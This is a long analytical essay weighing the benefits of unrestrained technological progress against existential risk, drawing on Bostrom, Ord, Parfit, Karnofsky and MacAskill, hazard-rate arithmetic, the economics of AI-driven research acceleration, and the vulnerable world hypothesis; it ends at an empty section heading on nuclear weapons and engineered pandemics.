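# Unrestrained technological progress over the coming centuries: weighing its benefits against existential risk

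## The question and the terms it needs

Technological progress has made people richer and longer-lived. Since 1945 it has also given them weapons that can kill a large part of the human race, and if it continues for centuries it will presumably do more of both. The question is whether, if nobody can effectively restrain any of it, the expected benefits of further progress outweigh the risk that some invention destroys civilization or permanently damages it. Scientists, philosophers and economists have worked on parts of this question for about a hundred years. They disagree on the answer, partly because they use the same words to compare different things.

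Unrestrained progress means technological development that no person or institution can delay, reorder or refuse when it turns dangerous. It need not be fast, since research slowed by a lack of money is unrestrained if nobody could stop a dangerous line of work. A society that develops technology quickly has restraint if it can choose not to build a particular thing. Ordinary regulation, such as drug licensing, does not by itself establish restraint if a firm refused permission in one country can carry on in another.

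### A century of argument

The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane put the problem in its modern form in a Cambridge lecture in February 1923, published as *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (Haldane 1924). He thought it unlikely that anyone could stop scientific research, because capitalism protects scientists as a source of profit, rival nations will not give up the advantage, and even a collapse of civilization would probably postpone the problem by only a few thousand years. He called the prospect hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers. The philosopher Bertrand Russell doubted that it would. In *Icarus, or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) replied that science increases the power of rulers, whose purposes were at present mainly evil. He thought the only solid hope was a world government imposed by force, but ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilization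 might be preferable. The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* faults both men for offering no clear moral goal against which to judge progress, so that technological change becomes an end in itself.

In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955), a mathematician then on the United States Atomic Energy Commission, argued that industry had absorbed its own disruptions since the mid-eighteenth century by spreading over more territory, and that the earth was now running out of room. He also denied that selective restraint could work. He wrote that the parts of technology depend on one another so closely that in the long run nothing short of "a total elimination of all technological progress" would suffice. He recommended only day-to-day judgment and, in closing words reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, "patience, flexibility, intelligence."

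*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, turned attention from weapons to growth itself. In its computer model, rising population and output deplete resources and increase pollution. The idea that survival might require slower development dates back at least to that report, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), an economic model of technology and survival.

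In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat extinction as a distinct kind of disaster. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and a few survivors could still have most of human history ahead of them.

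*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) shifted the worry from governments to individuals. Bill Joy, cofounder of Sun Microsystems, feared that small groups could use robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology for mass destruction with knowledge alone, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

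The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard definition of existential risk in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restates it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or permanently ruin most of its chances of a good future. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of reaching 2100 intact and stressed error and terror by small groups. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) conjectured that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain unless the world changes how it governs itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the probability of each danger and put the total at one in six for the coming century.

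### Five alternatives

These writers were arguing about more than one policy. The Club of Rome's critics of growth wanted less of nearly everything, while Joy wanted researchers in three fields not to pursue certain work. An example helps to distinguish the possible policies. Suppose that biology will eventually yield a cheap method for building new pathogens, and a way to detect an unknown disease early and produce a vaccine within days.

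At full speed, both inventions arrive as soon as money and talent allow, in whatever order they happen to come. Under a uniform slowdown, both arrive later and in the same order. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord distinguishes a delay, which shifts the whole future back by a fixed time, from a slow-down, which stretches it, so that a century's progress takes 101 years and a millennium's takes 1,010. Under a permanent halt, neither invention ever arrives, and the world keeps its existing dangers, including nuclear arsenals, for as long as it lasts.

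Changing the order of inventions would mean developing the vaccine method first and holding back the pathogen method until the defense works. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up protective ones. Joy's proposal is the extreme case, in which the dangerous invention is held back permanently.

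Finally, limits on use allow both inventions but restrict what people do with them. A state might confine pathogen work to a few licensed laboratories and pay for disease surveillance everywhere. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write this as C = A·x, where A is the consumption that technology makes possible, C is actual consumption, and x is between 0 and 1. A value of x below 1 represents bans on risky processes and resources used for safety instead of consumption.

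Evidence about one of these policies often has little bearing on another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up all technology together typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They also state that this result does not cover bringing some technologies forward without the rest, so it cannot refute a proposal to delay engineered pathogens alone. Von Neumann's objection does apply to that proposal. If inventions are inseparable, a selective delay either fails or grows into a permanent halt. How inseparable they are is a factual question, and the answer probably differs by field. A vaccine platform shares a good deal of biology with a method for engineering pathogens, but very little with a hydrogen bomb.

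### Catastrophe and the arithmetic of survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, over a stated period or ever. A war that killed most people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, because humanity's prospects would not be permanently lost. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild, even after a complete collapse, and asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain what would prevent recovery. He also counts any intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", so people altering their own biology beyond recognition would not in itself be an existential catastrophe.

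Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of feasible technology; flawed realisation, in which it reaches them in a dismal and irreparable way; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong. Including stagnation makes a permanent halt to technological progress an existential catastrophe by definition, whatever life under it is like. A population that stopped at a comfortable level of technology and lived on for a million years would have forgone a great deal, but its loss would hardly be as complete as extinction. A narrower definition, close to the one Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, is fairer to the alternatives because it allows a halt to be compared with the dangers it is supposed to avoid. Whether stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe therefore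 depends on the definition used.

Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that becomes extremely hard to reverse and shapes the long-term future. It overlaps with existential catastrophe, but a locked-in order may be good, mediocre or terrible, and only the worst cases amount to a loss of humanity's prospects. Russell's world government is an early example of the difficulty. He hoped that its rulers would grow milder once they felt secure, but he could not guarantee that they would.

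Small annual risks add up over long periods. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the hazard rate over a period is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of surviving the period is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. For illustration, a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year over 500 years gives X = 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 39 percent rather than 50 because civilization can perish only once, so the hazard in later centuries applies only if civilization has survived the earlier ones.

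What happens later depends on whether the rate falls. The table compares a constant rate of 0.1 percent with one that starts there and falls smoothly, halving every hundred years.

| Years from now | X, constant rate | Survival | X, rate halving each century | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.14 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 5.00 | 0.7% | 0.14 | 87% |

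If the hazard rate stays constant, however low, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the exact condition for long-run survival, which is that the cumulative risk must stay finite over all future time. This roughly requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero eventually. The time of perils hypothesis is the hope that it will do so once humanity gets through a dangerous present. The arithmetic is not evidence for or against this hypothesis.

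The same total risk can come from two sources that respond differently to the pace of progress. State risk accrues for as long as civilization stays at a given level of technology, so staying twice as long means twice the cumulative risk. Examples are nuclear arsenals on alert and the natural danger from asteroids. Transition risk comes from developing a new technology. If each of ten future inventions carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe when someone first tries it, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60 percent, whether they come within a century or a millennium. The 5 percent may well depend on how much care goes into each attempt, in which case pace matters again. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, suggests artificial intelligence as perhaps the clearest case of transition risk, and finds no general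 presumption for or against postponing such a step. Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. The first experiments with a new pathogen method could go wrong, and afterwards the method remains available to anyone who learns it.

### Three choices of value

Two people can agree on every probability above and still reach opposite conclusions because they weigh the outcomes differently. Most of that difference comes from how much they discount the future, how quickly they think additional benefits lose value (the curvature of utility), and how much moral weight they give to people who may never exist.

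Discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight the later it comes. Discounting money is uncontroversial, because a thousand dollars does less good for someone in a far richer century and because invested money earns interest. Ord accepts these reasons for discounting money but denies that they apply to wellbeing itself. The dispute is over pure time preference, which gives later wellbeing less weight merely for being later. At 1 percent a year, a good year of life five centuries from now counts for about 1/145 of the same year today, and at 2 percent for about 1/20,000. Almost everything then depends on what the next few generations gain or lose. Ord sides with most moral philosophers, and with the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod, in setting the rate at zero. He also points to experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits went to others. Some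 economists answer that without discounting, an endless future has infinite value and comparisons become impossible. Ord avoids this by considering only futures of finite length, which seems a reasonable limit for a question about centuries.

Even at a rate of zero, there is still one reason to discount a future benefit, which is that civilization may not survive to enjoy it. The 61 percent calculated above is this discount for year 500. Applying it to the benefits and then deducting the same risk elsewhere would count that risk twice.

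The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. In the usual formula, the value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If γ equals 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so there is always more to gain. If γ is above 1, the utility of consumption has an upper limit. With γ at 2 and present consumption set at 1, the gain from reaching a level c is 1 − 1/c. Doubling consumption then provides half of all the wellbeing that further increases could ever add, and a tenfold rise provides 90 percent. Very rich people would therefore have little to gain from the next invention and a great deal to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury because people give up more consumption to stay alive as they grow richer. But the limit applies to what a person can enjoy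 within a year, and extra years of life are not subject to it in the same way. A high γ therefore weakens the case for new consumer goods much more than the case for new medicine.

The largest estimates in this debate depend on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. This estimate assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether the person already exists or depends on our choices. On a person-affecting view, the second assumption is wrong, because an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction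 is worth about 80 lives, even if the catastrophe would otherwise have come in their lifetimes. This also reverses Parfit's comparison, since most of the harm of extinction then lies in the deaths of the first 99 percent of people.

Someone who rejects Bostrom's sum can still care about preventing extinction. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases this concern on loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Bostrom also mentions that we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. These are reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't determine how many cures or how much prosperity one should give up to avoid a small chance of it.

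A strict person-affecting view also removes much of the case for progress. Decisions about technology change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive will be a person who would have existed anyway. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On such a view, neither the health and wealth of people in the twenty-fifth century nor the possibility that nobody is alive then counts. The comparison is largely between what new technology can do for people already alive and their own chance of dying in a catastrophe.

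## Counting the benefits of continued progress

### What progress has delivered

In 1800 roughly 43 percent of children died before age five, according to historical reconstructions. The United Nations estimates that the share was 3.7 percent in 2023, or about 4.8 million deaths. At the 1800 rate, with some 130 million births a year, about 56 million children would die annually. Average life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. Extreme poverty, which the World Bank now defines as living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices, affected roughly two in five people in 1990 and about one in ten in 2025. Estimates for 1820 are three quarters or more, though they rest on much thinner data and a different definition.

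Advocates of progress build on this record. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a society should maximize its sustainable rate of growth, within the limits of human rights, because small differences in growth compound. He calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Cowen gives future wellbeing almost full weight, and he does not count growth that ends in collapse as sustainable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He holds that any slowing of AI causes deaths, and he lists existential risk among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2024) that progress creates new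 dangers. He wants people to treat them as problems to solve, and he counts safety among the achievements of progress.

The record is strong evidence that past progress was worth having, but weaker evidence about the value of the next invention. Much of the recent fall in poverty came from poor countries adopting methods that rich countries already used. In the safest countries only 2 or 3 children in 1,000 die before age five, so existing medicine, sanitation and food could in principle prevent more than nine tenths of the world's remaining child deaths. Those deaths could still be prevented if invention stopped, as long as known methods kept spreading. New inventions matter more for cancer, dementia and aging, which kill people in rich countries too.

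Another problem, which Ord raises, is how much credit a discovery deserves. If someone else would have made it ten years later, making it now adds only ten years of its benefits. Waiting ten more years for penicillin would have been terrible, but never having it would have been far worse. The historical totals compare progress with no progress at all, whereas most decisions about technology only change when inventions arrive, or in what order.

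### How long growth can continue

If output grows 2 percent a year, it is about 7 times as large after a century and about 380 times as large after three. How much this adds to wellbeing depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and 300 years bring between eight and nine doublings. If γ is 2, the first century provides 86 percent of all the wellbeing that higher consumption could ever add, and the next two centuries provide most of the rest.

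Growth of 2 percent a year probably cannot last long by historical standards. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years at this rate, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. This is not strictly impossible, because output measures value rather than weight. Karnofsky can imagine technology achieving it, but he thinks it much more likely that new ideas and resources would run out first.

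Energy sets a closer limit on growth. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century, it will exceed all of that sunlight in about 400 years. Before then, either economic growth must require much less energy or much of industry must move off the planet.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky addresses the natural reaction that a limit to growth thousands of years away can wait. He tries to view the present as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the current rate of growth has only just begun. This is a fair reason to call our period unusual, but it does not rule out three more centuries of 2 percent growth. The limit matters sooner if growth speeds up. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years.

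Karnofsky expects growth to end in stagnation, in collapse, or in an explosion that quickly reaches physical limits. He thinks an explosion would fit the long-run trend, because growth has accelerated over thousands of years. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, fitted a curve to that history, and it implies infinite growth within this century. Karnofsky takes "infinite" to mean the fastest growth that physical limits allow. He acknowledges that researchers dispute whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve.

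### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most developed argument for an explosion, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, since the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the models need about ten times less of it to run. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it fairly likely that AI systems together will match the world's human researchers within two decades. Total research effort would then grow almost as fast as AI's share of it.

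Progress at ten times the present rate needs much more than ten times the research, because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort must rise about 600-fold in ten years, which is close to doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. In their simple model, this increase produces the equivalent of more than 300 years of progress at the current pace.

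The model treats research as pure thought, but research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and drug trials that nobody can hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that better analysis would get more out of each experiment, and that investors would pay for many more experiments. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even if these obstacles raise the research effort needed another tenfold. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth while medicine stood still. That may be true as a measure of knowledge, but patients waiting for a drug trial would gain very little from it.

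Fast progress may also be harder to use well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, but people still think and negotiate at the same speed as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions should prepare for accelerated progress, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress.

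The newest evidence addresses a narrower question, which is whether AI now improves AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the process with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computation they need to reach a given ability, let C be the capabilities of AI systems, and let İ be the rate at which researchers improve the algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

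(elasticity of İ to A) + (elasticity of İ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1.

The first term measures whether past improvements make the next ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1. The product that follows measures the new feedback, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. If the sum is below 1, a burst of progress fades out.

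Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate the strength of this feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models. The feedback is self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, so AI speeds up research, but not enough to be self-sustaining. The 9 percent figure is a rough calculation from poor data, and it seems to have been rising. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out the feedback passing the threshold in the near future.

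They also point out that faster AI research might not speed up the whole economy. AI might become very good at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while the broader abilities that most work requires improve slowly. Those gains could eventually spread to other tasks. Even within AI research, a component that runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency, and further progress then depends on whatever AI cannot yet improve.

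These findings count against MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, in which a software feedback loop accelerates progress, a possibility they gave roughly even odds. They do not refute the conservative scenario, which assumes no such loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate mathematical model, also finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. The conservative scenario still requires AI that can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking across the sciences, and neither of the 2026 models addresses whether such AI is coming. If it is, people now alive have the most to gain, since a sixty-year-old might receive the medicine of the next century.

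### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asks what humanity loses by reaching advanced technology late. He assumes that it could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. By these figures, speeding up technology by even one second seems to do more good than almost any other act.

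Bostrom concludes instead that anyone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. A delay therefore wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas a catastrophe loses all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use his title to mean the loss from extinction, but Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

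The conclusion depends on how long the future is, not on the enormous populations, which appear on both sides of the comparison. If humanity has a billion years ahead and each year is equally good, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. With a million years ahead, it is worth a delay of 10,000 years, and with 500 years, about five. The argument is therefore much weaker for someone who counts only the next few centuries, because a few years of earlier progress can then compete with a small reduction in risk.

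The argument changes again on a person-affecting view. Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space. Extinction would then shorten the lives of the six billion people alive in 2003 by about 40 years on average, a disaster he compares in scale to world poverty or disease. But he thinks it unwise to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough in our lifetimes below 1 percent. Such a breakthrough might give some people now alive enormously long and good lives if it came before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. This is the most serious moral argument for faster progress, and it depends on advances in medicine far more than on growth in wealth.

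### Advancing all progress by a year

Bostrom treats earlier progress as a benefit, though a small one compared with survival. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord questions whether it is a benefit at all. He imagines a burst of work that puts science, technology, the economy, institutions and morals permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. If life generally improves over time, this makes people better off in nearly every later year. Economists usually consider only this gain, but humanity will not last forever, and the value of the advance depends on what happens at the end.

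If humanity ends on a date that progress does not affect, perhaps because of an asteroid or the death of the sun, then advancing progress by a year replaces one year at the present quality of life with one at the final, higher quality. But if progress itself leads to the end, for example through an invention that destroys everyone soon after its discovery, humanity reaches that invention a year sooner. It loses a year at the present quality and gains nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

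The value of the future, V, is the area under the curve of quality of life. If v₀ is the present quality, v_end the final quality and δ the number of years gained, Ord shows that for small changes:

- with a fixed end date, V changes by about (v_end − v₀) × δ;
- with an end date that moves forward too, V changes by about −v₀ × δ.

If humanity lasts 500 years and quality of life at year t is 1 + 0.01t, quality rises from 1 to 6 and the area under the line is 1,750. If every advance comes a year sooner and the end date stays the same, humanity lives through the levels from year 1 to year 501, which total 1,755, and gains 5 units. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity lives through the levels from year 1 to year 500, which total about 1,749, and loses about 1 unit.

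Advancing progress can be good in expectation even if the end date is probably not fixed. If p is the probability that it is fixed, p only has to exceed v₀/v_end, which is one in six here. Ord gives an example in which the final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10 percent chance is enough, and he calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. The argument is weaker if quality of life levels off. If the best possible life is only twice as good as ours, p must exceed 50 percent.

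A permanent speed-up is harder to defend than a single year's advance, because it shortens the time humanity spends at every level, including the good ones near the end. Ord's method gives these results for the same 500-year future:

| Change | End date fixed | End moves forward too | Chance of a fixed end needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress one year ahead | +5 | −1 | 17% |
| All progress permanently 1% faster | +12.5 | −17.3 | 58% |

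The second row is closer to what many advocates of progress want, but Ord doubts that many speed-ups are permanent. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five places, so whoever began it first probably brought forward a change that was coming anyway, in which case the first row applies.

Ord argues that the value of advancing progress depends on how humanity ends, which most writing on progress does not discuss. He does not claim that advancing progress is bad. Evidence that past progress improved lives cannot show whether it was good overall, because the same progress may have brought the end closer without anyone noticing. He suggests that economists miss the problem because their models often run forever, so each generation can take benefits from the next without any generation bearing the final loss. Others apply pure time preference. A defender of progress can do this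 too, but must then argue that it is acceptable to take from later people because they count for less.

### Replies, and what the argument leaves open

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an essay on the blog Irrationality Community, gives defenders of progress a direct reply. It argues that futures in which civilization lasts until a fixed external limit are worth much more than futures in which it destroys itself. A civilization that destroys itself was probably badly governed, concentrated in one place and short-lived, while one that reaches the limit has had time to spread and to improve its values. Even if both kinds of future are equally likely, most of the value therefore lies in the second kind, where faster progress is good. The essay concludes that we should act as if we live in that kind of world.

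The reply is partly right, but Ord's formulas show where it goes too far. The gain from a year's advance depends on how good the final years are, not on how many years precede them. A civilization that lasts a billion years at a modest level gains no more from being a year ahead than one that lasts a thousand years at the same level. The case for speed therefore depends on expecting longer-lasting civilizations to reach a higher level. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* also concedes that self-inflicted endings may be much more likely. If they are 15 times as likely and the other futures only 10 times as valuable, slowing down is better. The larger problem, which the paper also concedes, is that speeding up may itself make a self-inflicted ending more likely. The reply compares two kinds of world but assumes that our choice does not affect which one we are in.

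Another defense of progress is that it protects humanity against natural disasters. Ord welcomes the idea but doubts it is enough, because the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, and progress seems to have created greater dangers than that. Some advocates argue that societies are more stable when their economies grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. Ord finds this plausible, but the argument supports faster growth where growth is 2 percent and perhaps slower growth where it is already 5 percent. Faster progress might also lower the total risk by shortening the time spent in danger. The result could then be positive again, because the end date would neither stay fixed nor simply move forward a year.

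The calculation also assumes that a year of the present world has positive value. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* says in a note that if animals matter morally, factory farming may have made the history of technology a net harm. If suffering on farms now outweighs everything good in human life, skipping a year of the present is a gain even when the end comes sooner, though few advocates of progress would want to rely on this argument.

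The argument also doesn't apply in the same way to advancing some fields while holding back others. If advancing everything would be bad and advancing vaccines would be good, then advancing the remaining fields must be worse than the average. Ord accepts that this might be a reason to favor moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay science and technology.

Finally, Ord does not challenge the claim that progress is better than stasis. In the 500-year example, a world that stopped at today's quality of life would accumulate 500 units, against 1,750 with progress. Even if progress destroyed humanity after 232 years, it would match the halted world's total. But the comparison assumes that both worlds face the same 500-year limit. If halting progress allowed humanity to survive for more than 1,750 years at today's quality of life, it would be better than 500 years of progress.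 We cannot tell from the historical gains which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how dangerous future inventions are and how long a halted civilization would last.

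## Finding the ways technology could destroy civilization

We can ask what properties a technology would need to destroy the civilization that made it, even though we can't yet examine future inventions. Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the best-known attempt to answer this.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that the urn contains at least one black ball.

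More precisely, Bostrom claims that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits" what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

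Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That would be far worse than both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophe, but sets it aside because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and regional destruction might be enough. Anyone who uses his argument to estimate existential risk must also explain how devastation would lead to permanent loss.

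He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization could survive by leaving the default condition, which for him means much stronger preventive policing and global governance. A vulnerability can also disappear by itself if protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to use the technology.

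### Four kinds of vulnerability

The simplest case is easy mass destruction, which Bostrom calls Type-1. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep such a discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Hundreds of people acting separately could then each destroy a city.

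The more damage one use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a disease in that year that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

A technology can also be dangerous because it gives powerful actors a reason to use it (Type-2a). By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither expected to find all the other's submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive nearly unharmed, and each would know that the other knew this. Fear of being struck first could then lead either government to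 attack, even if neither wanted a war.

In a third kind of vulnerability, Type-2b, nobody is powerful enough to cause the disaster alone. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the expected warming might be 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, but each driver and farmer would still add only a little to the warming. Bostrom also imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half the world to do it.

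Finally, an invention may carry a danger that its makers have missed (Type-0). In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations had correctly ruled it out. Bostrom thinks we may be lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one. He reserves Type-0 for cases in which even well-coordinated decision makers would have gone ahead. If the wartime scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway for fear of a German one, the underlying problem would have been their incentives.

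### How risk grows as capability spreads

The risk from easy mass destruction depends mostly on how many people are able to cause it. Suppose that 10,000 people could destroy civilization, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. The hazard rate is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1 percent a year. Over a century the cumulative risk X is 1, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1), about 63 percent, even though hardly any of these people would ever cause one.

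| People able to do it | Hazard rate per year | Chance within one year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | practically 100% |

If a million people are able to destroy civilization, the world faces as much risk in one year as it previously faced in a hundred. To bring the risk back down to its previous level, each person would have to be a hundred times less likely to use that ability.

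The calculation assumes that people act independently, that one act is enough and that every attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the figure for 10,000 people falls from 63 to about 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that anyone could develop the motive in any year. Bostrom instead estimates a share of the population, finding it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If the motive is a lasting trait, a random group of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. If new people replaced the whole group every 25 years, the risk over a century would be about 4 percent. For a group of a million, it would still be 98 percent. Whether the motive is a lasting trait therefore greatly affects the risk while few people have the capability, but has little effect once many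 do.

The same pattern explains why Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with such motives would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so his uncertainty spans several powers of ten, and halving the number of these people shifts the balance by less than a third of one power of ten. In the table, halving the yearly chance per person reduces the century's risk from 63 to 39 percent when 10,000 people have the capability, and makes practically no difference when a million do.

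### Nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics

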